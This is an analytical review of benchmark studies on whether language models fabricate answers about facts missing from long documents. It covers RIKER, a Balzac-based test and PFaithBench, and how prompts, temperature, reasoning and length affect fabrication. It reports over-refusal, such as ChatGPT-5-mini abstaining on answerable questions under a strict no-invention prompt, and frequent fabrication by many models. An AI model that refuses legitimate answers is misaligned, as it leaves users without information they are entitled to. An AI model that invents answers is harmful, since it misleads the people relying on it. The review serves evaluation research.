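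There is no reason to expect a model with 90% grounding accuracy to fabricate on 10% of absent-fact questions, but the score is based on that assumption. The two rates come from different questions, and a model that misreads one lease in ten might invent a missing fee every time or never. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap equals grounding accuracy minus the share of absent-fact questions answered correctly. It therefore measures how unevenly a model performs on the two kinds of question, but not how well it performs, as four imaginary models illustrate.

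| Behaviour | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always gives a specific wrong answer | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | −100 |
| Reads perfectly but never abstains | 100% | 100% | +100 |

A perfect model and a useless one both get a gap of zero. Among real models, Llama-3.2-1B had a grounding accuracy of 15% and a fabrication rate of 47%, so its gap was about −38. By Roig's threshold it would count as well-calibrated, although it does badly on both kinds of question. The gap is informative only when the models being compared have similar grounding accuracy, and then their fabrication rates already show the difference.

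### Temperature and endless repetition

Developers often set the temperature to zero when they want factual answers. Roig compared the four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of them. It gave the least fabrication in 42, and one of the higher temperatures did in the other 48. Roig presents this as evidence that temperature zero can increase hallucination for most models.

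This comparison sets the lowest temperature against the best of three higher ones. If temperature had no effect on fabrication, one of the higher settings would do best in about three-quarters of the 90 combinations, or roughly 68. A higher setting did best in only 48, so the count gives no general reason to raise the temperature to prevent fabrication, although doing so might help a particular model.

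The case against temperature 0.0 is stronger for endless repetition, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B did this in 14.05% of replies at temperature 0.0, 10.64% at 0.4, 6.34% at 0.7 and 2.05% at 1.0. At 200,000 tokens, GLM-4.7's rate fell from 2.59% at temperature 0.0 to 0.05% at 1.0. Most models had almost no such failures at 32,000 tokens.

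According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, a model at temperature zero will keep choosing it, while some randomness allows it to choose something else. This explanation seems reasonable, though the study did not test it. Repetition probably adds little to the fabrication rates, since it was rare on absent-fact questions in the first study.

### More tokens also meant more documents

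RIKER makes its inputs longer by adding documents. In the first study's main experiment, Roig used 110 documents at 32,000 tokens, 369 at 128,000 and 637 at 200,000. A model asked about a fee missing from one lease could take a figure from any of nine other leases at 32,000 tokens, and from any of 59 at 200,000.

The March paper gives no document counts, but it uses the same method, so the number of distractors very probably rose with length there too. The results therefore cannot show whether models fabricate more because the text is longer or because it contains more material that resembles the missing answer.

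The mix of documents also changed with length. Field reports made up 40% of the documents in the first study's shortest corpus and 60% in its longest. Each length had its own questions, and the share asking about nonexistent parties rather than missing fields may have varied. If models fabricate more often on one type of question, a different mix of questions would change the fabrication rate even if length had no effect.

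A company deciding whether to load its whole archive into the context window will add similar documents along with the extra tokens, so it needs to know the combined effect of length and similar documents. For someone with a single long contract, the RIKER results may overstate the risk. To separate the two causes, a tester could keep the leases and questions fixed and add unrelated text, or keep the length fixed and vary the number of similar leases.

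### Newer models on the same benchmark

For the March results, Roig tested only open-weight models available around the end of 2025, not proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. In June 2026, Lewis published RIKER results for 91 models, including some from OpenAI. Different versions and settings of one model count separately in this total, and 54 of the 91 entries have results at 200,000 tokens.

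Several newer models did far better. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, fabricated on 0.3% of absent-fact questions at 32,000 tokens, 0.5% at 128,000 and 0.3% at 200,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had rates of 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.7%. At 200,000 tokens, 18 of the 54 entries had rates below 10%, which no model in the March study achieved. High fabrication rates at that length are therefore avoidable.

Both models were set to generate reasoning before answering, which can greatly change the fabrication rate. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 fabricated on 15.9% of absent-fact questions with reasoning off and 1.6% with reasoning set to medium. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, the rate was 69.9% without reasoning and 2.0% with it. But Qwen3.6-27B's rate rose from 14.4% to 28.4% when reasoning was on.

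Fabrication again rose with length, and the rise was again clearer between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, fabrication rose for 45 of 72 entries and fell for 27. One of those falls, for DeepSeek-V3.1, probably reflects the serving anomaly that inflated its rate at 32,000 tokens. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, fabrication rose for 50 of 54 entries, fell for three and did not change for one. Many of these rises were small. From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the median rise was about 4.7 points and the mean about 7.3.

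Lewis concludes that input length affects fabrication less than it affects the ability to find and combine facts. This describes the typical model more accurately than "rises steeply" does, and it also fits the March results.

It is not an independent confirmation, however, because of the shared benchmark, the commercial ties and the apparent overlap in data described earlier. Lewis's summary page also describes the research as commissioned. The new results still confound length with number of documents. They do show that the March rates are a poor guide to newer models, and that buyers should test a model with the reasoning setting and input length they plan to use.

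## Telling the model not to make things up: a test on Balzac's novels

Roig told models what to reply when a fact was absent, but many users give no such instruction. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured how much one helps by giving four commercial models the same questions under an ordinary prompt and under one that forbade invention. The stricter prompt greatly reduced fabrication by ChatGPT-5-mini, but in long texts that model then missed more of the facts that were present. Length alone had little effect on fabrication, whereas with business records fabrication rose more steeply as the input grew.

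### How many of the 30 questions concern absent facts

The source text is a condensed version of *La Comédie humaine*, Honoré de Balzac's cycle of linked novels and stories. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili cut it to ten lengths and inserted invented facts at ten depths, which gives 100 combinations for each model and prompt. For each combination, the model answered 30 questions. Some were about a fact stated outright in the text, some required an inference from several facts, and the rest were about facts absent from the text. A model's "faithfulness" score is the share of questions about absent facts that it handles correctly.

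Ten of the 30 questions appear to concern absent facts. In a later part of the study, each score comes from a single quiz, and the scores for every question type are multiples of ten, as they would be with ten questions per type. The main results are also consistent with this count. Ten questions at each of ten depths would give 100 answers at a given length, and the scores at full length are whole numbers.

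Each model's overall faithfulness score therefore covers 1,000 answers per prompt, but perhaps only ten different questions. If the quiz was the same throughout, as the design suggests, one question that a model always got wrong would lower its score by ten points. The first RIKER test, which had 11 absent-fact questions, has the same weakness. The scores are a sound way to compare two prompts on these questions, but a poor estimate of how often a model would fabricate on others.

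### Faithfulness barely changed with length

Gemini-2.5-flash recalled 98.4% of the planted facts and scored 86.5% on faithfulness over all lengths. At one million tokens, its faithfulness score was still 86.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 83.2% on faithfulness and fell to 78.0% at its full context length.

Claude's fall of about five points is weak evidence of an effect. Even if the 100 answers at full length were independent, their standard error would be about four points. The fall also doesn't reappear in the scattered-fact tests described below, where Claude scored 83.3% at full length with the ordinary prompt. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 94.4% in the same tests, about eight points above its result in the main experiment at the same length. Moving the planted facts should have little effect on answers to questions about facts that were never planted, so differences of this size may be noise.

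Length and position did affect the other questions. ChatGPT-5-mini's performance was stable up to about 100,000 tokens, then dropped sharply as inputs approached its limit of 272,000. Claude's performance became erratic beyond 100,000 tokens, and its accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% when the facts lay between 20% and 60% of the way through the input. Long inputs hurt these two models' ability to find and combine facts more than their ability to recognise that a fact was absent.

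### What the two prompts ask for

The ordinary prompt is less neutral than it sounds, because a model could reasonably take it as a request for its best guess. If a fact is not stated explicitly, the model must give "the most logical answer" that follows clearly from the text without new assumptions. The prompt has no instruction for questions whose answer is neither stated nor inferable, but the model must still write one line per question and may not add an explanation.

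In the stricter prompt, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili kept those rules and added one requiring the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither states nor implies the answer. The rule also prohibits assumptions and any inference beyond the text, and ends with "Don't make it up."

This gives the model an acceptable way to abstain but also warns it against inference, although a third of the quiz seems to depend on inference. The option to abstain could account for most of the benefit, and the warning for most of the harm. A third prompt that allowed the model to abstain without warning it against inference would have helped to separate the two effects.

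Some evidence suggests that permission to abstain matters. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the instruction was removed from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. This is an extreme result from one training method, but it suggests that a model that can abstain may not do so unless instructed to.

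### What the stricter prompt gained and lost

With the stricter prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 89.8%. The share of absent-fact questions it got wrong fell by about three-fifths, from 25.9% to 10.2%. These shares are close to fabrication rates but could be slightly higher, because missing or irrelevant replies also score no point.

The stricter prompt lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's recall of stated facts in long texts. At 272,000 tokens, recall fell from 89% with the ordinary prompt to 72% with the stricter one. Its recall over all lengths with the stricter prompt was still 90.3%, so a developer who tried the instruction only on short documents could easily miss the problem. Gemini-2.5-flash's scores barely changed.

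Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute this loss, which they call the "safety tax", to over-refusal. They suggest that the model finds weaker evidence for a fact in a long text, and that a prompt demanding certainty then makes it reply that the fact is not mentioned. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, since the losses are concentrated in texts longer than about 60% of the model's limit and at depths from 40% to 100%, where a model that has trouble reading the text would probably be least confident in what it found. But they did not measure the model's confidence, so the mechanism is a guess.

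Over-refusal also makes the gain in faithfulness harder to interpret. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili acknowledge that some of ChatGPT-5-mini's high faithfulness scores on difficult texts probably came from indiscriminate refusals.

### Do other abstention instructions have the same cost?

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on short inputs of five passages. The ordinary prompt told the models to use only the passages, and a second prompt added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the passages did not contain the answer, the rule cut the share of questions answered from about 6% to 0.3%, averaged over the models and two question sets. Most of that drop came from one model on one set, where the share fell from 26.7% to 1.0%.

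When the passages did contain the answer, the models answered 79.3% of questions with the rule and 91.7% without it. Setiawan then checked the 378 answers that the rule had turned into abstentions. About 173 of them (45.8%) had been correct, which is about 6% of the 3,000 replies, and the rest had been wrong. Many users would prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, so the 12-point drop overstates the harm. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's recall scores count only correct answers, so their 17-point drop is a loss of correct answers, but the scores would not show whether the stricter prompt also removed wrong ones.

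Two other studies found a trade-off on different material. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which an instruction alone eliminated fabrication by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models then abstained on 10% of the answerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, calls abstention prompts a "coarse global control". On one of its two benchmarks, the prompt greatly improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

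The prompt's wording can also matter. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compares four prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The prompt with negative examples produced both the most correct abstentions and the most unnecessary ones.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) is the main counterexample. It added a calmly worded instruction to a general system prompt, telling models not to guess and to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The models abstained more often, with no significant drop in how often they answered questions that warranted an answer. This suggests that such a drop is avoidable, at least on short questions. It remains unclear whether the same is true for long texts, where most of ChatGPT-5-mini's drop occurred.

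### When the facts are scattered

In the main experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili inserted the facts for a quiz at one chosen depth in the text. They also tested nine patterns for distributing the facts through the text, including an even spread, a cluster around the middle, two clusters, and a weighting towards the beginning or end. For these tests, every text was the model's maximum length, and each combination of model, prompt and pattern had one quiz with ten questions of each type.

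The table pools the nine patterns, so each percentage covers 90 answers.

| Model | Recall, ordinary prompt | Recall, stricter prompt | Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | Faithfulness, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 81.1 | 81.1 | 94.4 | 98.9 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 72.2 | 48.9 | 70.0 | 91.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 97.8 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 98.9 |

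ChatGPT-5-mini shows the same trade-off as in the main experiment. It answered 19 more absent-fact questions correctly but recalled 21 fewer stated facts. Deepseek-v3.2-chat, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili describe as robust, may also have lost some recall. It answered three more absent-fact questions correctly and recalled eight fewer stated facts.

Whether the stricter prompt is worthwhile depends on how often the user asks about absent facts. If *c* is the number of points lost on recall and *g* the number gained on faithfulness, the prompt increases the total of correct replies when absent-fact questions make up more than

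*c* ÷ (*c* + *g*)

of the questions. By these figures the threshold is about 53% for ChatGPT-5-mini, 73% for Deepseek-v3.2-chat and 25% for Claude. Gemini lost nothing, so the prompt helped at any mix. Someone who considers a fabricated answer three times worse than a missed fact should multiply *g* by three, which lowers ChatGPT-5-mini's threshold to about 27%.

### Is it the scattering that does the damage?

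Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of performance when relevant facts are dispersed "distributional collapse." Other work makes it plausible that dispersal causes difficulty. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on training models to handle long inputs, cites several studies in which retrieval got sharply worse as the relevant facts became more numerous and scattered.

But ChatGPT-5-mini's results do not fit the name. With the ordinary prompt, it recalled all ten facts when they were spread evenly, six when they followed a normal distribution, and none when they followed a Lorentzian distribution. The last two distributions both peak in the middle, so the model seems to have trouble with facts in the middle of a very long text, however close together they are. Claude did poorly on several patterns, including the even one, so dispersal may matter more for that model.

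The nine patterns change the position of the facts and the distance between them at the same time. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) introduced a benchmark that varies the two separately. It has 7,040 test items, most with about ten relevant pieces of information. A similar design with absent-fact questions would show whether position or distance affects fabrication.

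### Ten answers from one quiz

Each score in the scattered-fact tests comes from ten answers in one quiz. These answers are not independent, because they all depend on the same text, arrangement of facts and prompt. If the model fails to use the relevant part of the text, it can get all ten wrong for that one reason.

The scores show this in four of ChatGPT-5-mini's 18 quizzes, where the model got every question about a present fact wrong, including those that required inference, and every question about an absent fact right. A model that replied "not mentioned" to all 30 questions would get the same scores. Empty output is a less likely cause, since a missing reply earns no point.

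On the normal distribution, ChatGPT-5-mini's recall fell from six out of ten with the first prompt to zero with the second. If the answers were independent and the prompts made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. But if the model simply abstained throughout the second quiz, there is effectively one observation per prompt instead of ten, and that calculation greatly overstates the evidence.

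Counting whole quizzes gives a more cautious comparison. The all-abstention pattern appeared in three of nine quizzes with the stricter prompt and one of nine with the ordinary prompt. If the prompt made no difference, there would still be about a 29% chance of at least three of the four cases occurring with the stricter one. The stricter prompt may well make such failures more common, but these 18 quizzes aren't enough to establish that.

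The evidence for a smaller effect is stronger. In the six patterns where ChatGPT-5-mini never scored zero, its recall still fell from 88% to 73%, with drops in four patterns and no change in two. Together with the losses across many lengths and depths in the main experiment, this is fairly convincing evidence that the model over-refuses. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the 17-point fall at full length could come from as few as two of ten quizzes.

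### The judge and the newer models

GPT-5-mini graded the replies against an answer key. OpenAI makes both GPT-5-mini and ChatGPT-5-mini, one of the models tested, so the grading might be biased towards that model's style of answer. Even so, ChatGPT-5-mini had the lowest faithfulness of the four models with the ordinary prompt.

A different grading error could exaggerate the benefit of the stricter prompt. With that prompt, the right reply to an absent-fact question is a fixed phrase, which is easy to recognise. With the ordinary prompt, each model must say in its own words that the text has no answer. If the judge model marked some of these replies wrong, the ordinary prompt would look worse than it was. A person could check for this error by reading a sample of the replies under each prompt.

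The companies have since released newer models, and a later test had very different results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an invented world of 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures. The models fabricated nothing in 5,760 trials about absent facts, at lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Their recall was nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, so they were not avoiding fabrication merely by abstaining on every question. Near their length limits, however, outright refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%, so the lack of fabrication there is little evidence that a model can tell a present fact from an absent one.

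Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both studies and got about one in six absent-fact questions wrong on the Balzac text. The ordinary prompt's request for the most logical answer may have encouraged it to guess. Balzac's novels are also famous, so a model might fill a gap in the condensed text with what it learned about the characters in training. It could not do this for Eliav's invented guilds. Running the Balzac questions with Eliav's prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

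## The same question with and without the answer in the text

The tests described so far use different questions for absent facts than for present ones, so the wording of a question may hint that the model should abstain. A paired test removes that hint by asking each question twice, once with a text that contains enough information to answer it and once with a text that doesn't. The model passes only if it answers correctly with the first text and abstains with the second. In a paired test published in October 2026, open-weight models fabricated answers to an average of 39% of questions with insufficient text, even though the prompt told them not to guess. The texts were short, so this rate may not apply to book-length inputs.

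### Four outcomes for each question

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in both versions. The table shows how many pairs have each outcome.

| With sufficient text | With insufficient text | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Abstains | 60 | 40 |
| Correct answer | Gives an answer | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answer or abstains | Abstains | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answer or abstains | Gives an answer | 20 | 0 |

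Both models have a grounding accuracy of 70% and a fabrication rate of 30%, so the separate averages don't distinguish them. But model C passes 60 pairs and model D only 40. Model D answers 30 of the questions both when the text supports an answer and when it doesn't, which suggests that the text has little effect on whether it answers them.

### How PFaithBench makes its pairs

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PFaithBench from existing question sets. Its 3,344 pairs fall into four groups:

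- **Multi-hop** (1,000 pairs): the question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. To make the text insufficient, the researchers replaced one of the needed passages with an irrelevant one.
- **Single-hop** (762 pairs): one Wikipedia passage contains the answer. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the passage to remove it. For example, a passage dating compulsory education to "Massachusetts in 1852" lost those words and otherwise stayed the same.
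- **Original** (791 pairs): the passage agrees with the real world, and the same model removed the answer.
- **Counterfactual** (791 pairs): the questions are the same as in the previous group, but the passage gives a false answer, which the model is supposed to accept.

Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and rejected more than a fifth because they still supported the answer or had similar faults. The paper says that people also verified the 1,000 multi-hop pairs, but all of those were kept, so some may still be answerable.

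Zhang and colleagues do not give text lengths, but the Massachusetts passage has fewer than 100 words. They prompted models to use only the text, to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. A judge model then compared each reply with the reference answer and marked the reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

### Most models fabricate more than they over-refuse

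The paper reports results for 39 models, but 12 of these are other models on the list with reasoning mode switched on, so there are 27 different models. All are open-weight, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table gives results for seven entries, as percentages averaged over the four groups. Zhang and colleagues call fabrication "over-answering" and over-refusal "over-abstention".

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate | Over-refusal rate | Pairs passed |
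|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 67.5 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 78.5 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.2 | 29.2 | 9.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4 | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on passed the most pairs of any entry but still failed more than a third. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on had the highest grounding accuracy of all 39 entries but passed only a third of the pairs, because it fabricated on more than half of the questions with insufficient text. Olmo-3-7B passed about as few, because it often failed to answer correctly when the text was sufficient.

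Fabrication was more common than over-refusal, with a mean rate of 39% compared with 11%. By the averages in the results table, 34 of the 39 entries fabricated more often than they over-refused (the paper's text says 35). Sampling error in each group is only about three or four percentage points for a rate near 50%, so it cannot explain a difference this large.

Turning on reasoning raised the fabrication rate for 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it. All 12 are Qwen models, so the result may not apply to other developers' models. On RIKER, reasoning sharply reduced fabrication by GPT-5.4, but it increased fabrication by Qwen3.6-27B on both RIKER and PFaithBench.

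### What the pairs add to the averages

Zhang and colleagues report that models do worse on pairs than on either version alone, and conclude that separate scores can hide unfaithful behaviour. But some drop is to be expected, because a model must succeed on both versions to pass a pair. It would be better to compare the pass rate on pairs with the product of the two separate success rates, which is the expected pass rate if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other.

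On the multi-hop questions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 82.1% correctly with sufficient text and abstained on 62.8% with insufficient text. The product of these rates is 51.6%, close to the 50.0% of pairs the model passed. For all 39 entries, the pass rate on these questions was about one to six points below the product, so the two averages would have predicted the pair scores fairly well. The small shortfall suggests that models tend slightly to treat both versions of a question alike.

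The greater benefit of pairing is that a model can't use the type of question to decide whether to abstain. In the same paper, a model apparently learned that shortcut when its training data allowed it. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions with sufficient text and single-hop questions with insufficient text. Afterwards it fabricated on 63.4% of multi-hop questions and over-refused on 61.7% of single-hop ones. When they reversed which type had sufficient text, it over-refused on 95.6% of multi-hop questions and fabricated on 83.2% of single-hop ones.

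Training on both versions of each question worked much better. The share of multi-hop pairs that the model passed rose from 30.0% to 61.0%, and the share of single-hop pairs from 39.5% to 75.3%.

Poorly matched test questions can allow a similar shortcut. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes a check on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, that counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, but scored only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. RIKER's questions about nonexistent parties might have this weakness, since a model could notice that the names don't appear in the text.

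*MuSiQue* (2021) already included answerable and unanswerable versions of multi-hop questions and scored them in pairs. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reverses the design, with 800 pairs that keep the paragraph fixed and change the question. This controls for the topic and style of the text, but the wording of the question can again reveal whether it is answerable.

### How much fabrication comes from stored knowledge?

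A model asked when Massachusetts first required schooling may answer "1852" without the passage because it learned the date in training. Zhang and colleagues call this "internal knowledge leakage". They take the questions whose text is insufficient to answer them and measure the share for which the model still gives the reference answer. Average leakage ranged from 5.8% for the Olmo models to 14.7% for the Llama models. Within most families, leakage was higher for larger models, which generally retain more facts from training.

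Dividing leakage by the fabrication rate gives the share of fabricated answers that matched the reference, which was between 15% and 41% depending on the model family. This share underestimates stored knowledge, because a model that answers a counterfactual question from memory gives the true answer, which the judge marks as wrong. Excluding the counterfactual questions, and assuming they produced no matches, raises the range to about 19% to 54%. The remaining answers may be guesses, details borrowed from the text or things the model remembers incorrectly.

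The results with sufficient text are better evidence that models use stored knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B answered 85.5% of questions correctly when the passage agreed with real-world facts, but only 30.3% when it contradicted them. Over-refusal accounts for little of that drop. The model gave wrong answers about half the time on the counterfactual passages, compared with 7% on the originals.

But a model can also reach a true answer by combining stored knowledge with the passage. In one case that Zhang and colleagues present as leakage, the question asks for the singer Camila Cabello's native language. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered "Catalan" when the altered passage included that statement. Without it, the model answered "Spanish", writing that Cabello was born in Havana, according to the passage, and that Spanish is Cuba's official language. This answer used stored knowledge about Cuba but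 didn't need any about Cabello.

Asking every question without the text would help separate these explanations. If the model gave the same answer without the passage, stored knowledge would be the likely source. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, so their results show that stored knowledge contributes to fabrication but not how much.

### Deciding whether a text is sufficient

PFaithBench creates insufficient texts, but many texts that search retrieves are already insufficient. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to identify them in *Sufficient Context*. They call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer differs from the reference answer. A text with a factual error can therefore still be sufficient.

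Joren and colleagues tested automatic labelling against human labels for 115 question-text pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 107 of the 115 human labels (93%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 96%). Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched 81%. They then used Gemini to label three question sets, with the texts cut to at most 6,000 tokens.

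The human-labelled results avoid the labeller's errors, but only 52 of the 115 texts were insufficient. On those 52, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an answer 50.0% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.2% and GPT-4o 38.5%. Because the sample is small, each rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. All three models date from 2024.

These rates are higher than the paper's "hallucination" rates, which exclude correct answers. GPT-4o's 38.5% consists of 15.4% wrong answers and 23.1% correct ones. The correct ones still count as fabrication because the text did not support them.

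Correct answers were more common in the larger question sets, where the three models correctly answered between 33% and 61% of the questions whose texts Gemini had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues think stored knowledge explains most of these answers. They also found other causes, including lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, texts that supplied one missing step, and labelling mistakes.

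### Can insufficient text be worse than none?

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the topic may make a model more confident.

Much of this fall may be desirable, because a model should abstain less when most of the texts contain the answer. The figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, for which 77.4% of the texts were sufficient.

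*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, gives a more direct comparison for Gemma, a smaller open-weight model. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Most of the extra wrong answers probably replaced abstentions rather than correct answers, since a small model is unlikely to have known so many of the answers.

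It is reasonable to think that insufficient text can increase fabrication, but the size of the increase is less certain. The first figure appears to cover the whole question set, while the second covers only questions with insufficient texts. Those questions may have been harder, so the 56-point rise shouldn't be taken as the effect of insufficient text. Asking Gemma the same questions with no text and with insufficient text would measure that effect.

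### When is a fact absent?

A text can imply a fact without stating it. A lease that gives an annual rent of $28,800 answers a question about the monthly rent, even if "$2,400" appears nowhere. The model that rewrote PFaithBench's passages was told to change only sentences that mentioned the answer, so clues such as Cabello's birthplace could remain. The students then had to decide whether those clues were enough to answer the question.

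Researchers differ on which inferences a model may draw from a text. The instructions in *RefusalBench* (2025) allow common-sense inference and basic mathematics, but only on information in the passages. Joren and colleagues allow an answer to be inferred from indirect evidence in the text. If the text says only that Ali lives in Paris, the country is uncertain because there is also a Paris in Texas, but if it also mentions a train journey from Paris to Marseille, the reader can infer that the country is France. Under either rule, it is debatable whether being born in Havana is enough to infer someone's native language. A test should therefore tell models which inferences it allows, or it may count a reasonable inference as fabrication.

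A related problem arises when the text contains only part of the evidence. A lease may say that the pet deposit is "as set out in Schedule B" when Schedule B is missing. Answering "I don't know" is correct but doesn't tell the reader that the missing schedule should give the amount. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes asking models what information is missing instead of only whether the text is sufficient. It notes that a model can label a text insufficient for the wrong reason, which a yes-or-no label would not reveal.

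Labelling errors also limit how precisely anyone can measure fabrication. *SELD* (2026) reports that *MuSiQue* checked 50 of its labels by hand and confirmed 45. If a tenth of the supposedly insufficient texts actually contained the answer, a perfect model would have a measured fabrication rate of 10%. Errors on this scale matter when comparing good models, but they could not produce PFaithBench's average of 39%.

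### From short passages to long documents

Short-text results don't reliably predict which model will fabricate less on a long text. On PFaithBench, Llama-3.1-8B fabricated on 48.7% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 29.2%. On RIKER at 32,000 tokens, the larger model had the higher rate. The tests also differ in their documents, prompts and scoring, so length may not be the cause of the reversal.

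Models may rely more on stored knowledge as the input gets longer. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports this pattern in older models, including Mistral-7B, even when the text contradicted that knowledge. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), accuracy averaged 76.2% when the planted evidence agreed with common knowledge and 69.2% when it did not, and it was lower in the second case across the lengths tested. However, both experiments concern facts that the text contradicts, and a model might behave differently when the text doesn't contain the answer.

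*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) included unanswerable questions about long clinical records. On average, four models handled 14.8% of these questions correctly when given the full context and 33.5% when given only passages retrieved for their similarity in meaning to the question. This fits the idea that more text makes abstention harder, but the two inputs differ in content as well as length.

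Paired tests are also possible with longer documents, though it is harder to be sure that a fact has been fully removed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses multi-page documents, hiding or cropping the pages that contain the evidence while leaving the question unchanged. In a long contract, the same figure might also appear in a summary or an appendix, so the tester would have to find every copy. A generator like RIKER's could avoid this problem by producing two collections that differ only in whether one lease sets a pet deposit. Asking for that deposit in both collections, at several lengths, would show whether a model that abstains correctly on a short text still does so on a long one.

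## Experiments that separate length from distractors and wording

RIKER's longer inputs also contain more documents that resemble each other, so its results can't separate the effect of length from that of distractors. Other researchers have varied one factor at a time. Models became less accurate when the text was longer, when it contained distractors, and when the question shared few words with the passage that answered it. Nearly all of these experiments use questions that the text answers, so they measure accuracy and give only indirect evidence about fabrication.

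### Filler with nothing in it

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length worsens performance even when a model can easily find the facts. They split short problems into evidence and question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one block at the top of the input, where models tend to find it most easily. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50 variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and writing short programs.

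A separate prompt tested retrieval by instructing the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B passed this test on 97% of the multiple-choice problems, both in short form and with 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler. With the filler, its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Retrieval was imperfect on other tasks. In the addition task at 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 83% of the problems perfectly but solved 11%, so on at least 72% of the problems it could recite everything it needed but gave a wrong answer.

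The recital scores show that the model can find the evidence when told to recite it. They don't show that it found the evidence while solving the problem, because the solving prompt didn't require a recital. The recital prompt also required an answer after the recital, and those answers would have helped to show whether it did, but the paper reports only the recital scores.

Essays may distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so Du and colleagues also tried blank spaces as filler, first between the evidence and the question and then in front of both. In a final version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence and the question as far apart as before. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost at 30,000 tokens.

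| Task | Accuracy on short prompt | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks in front | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | about 96% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | about 87% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Multiple choice | about 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Programming | about 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

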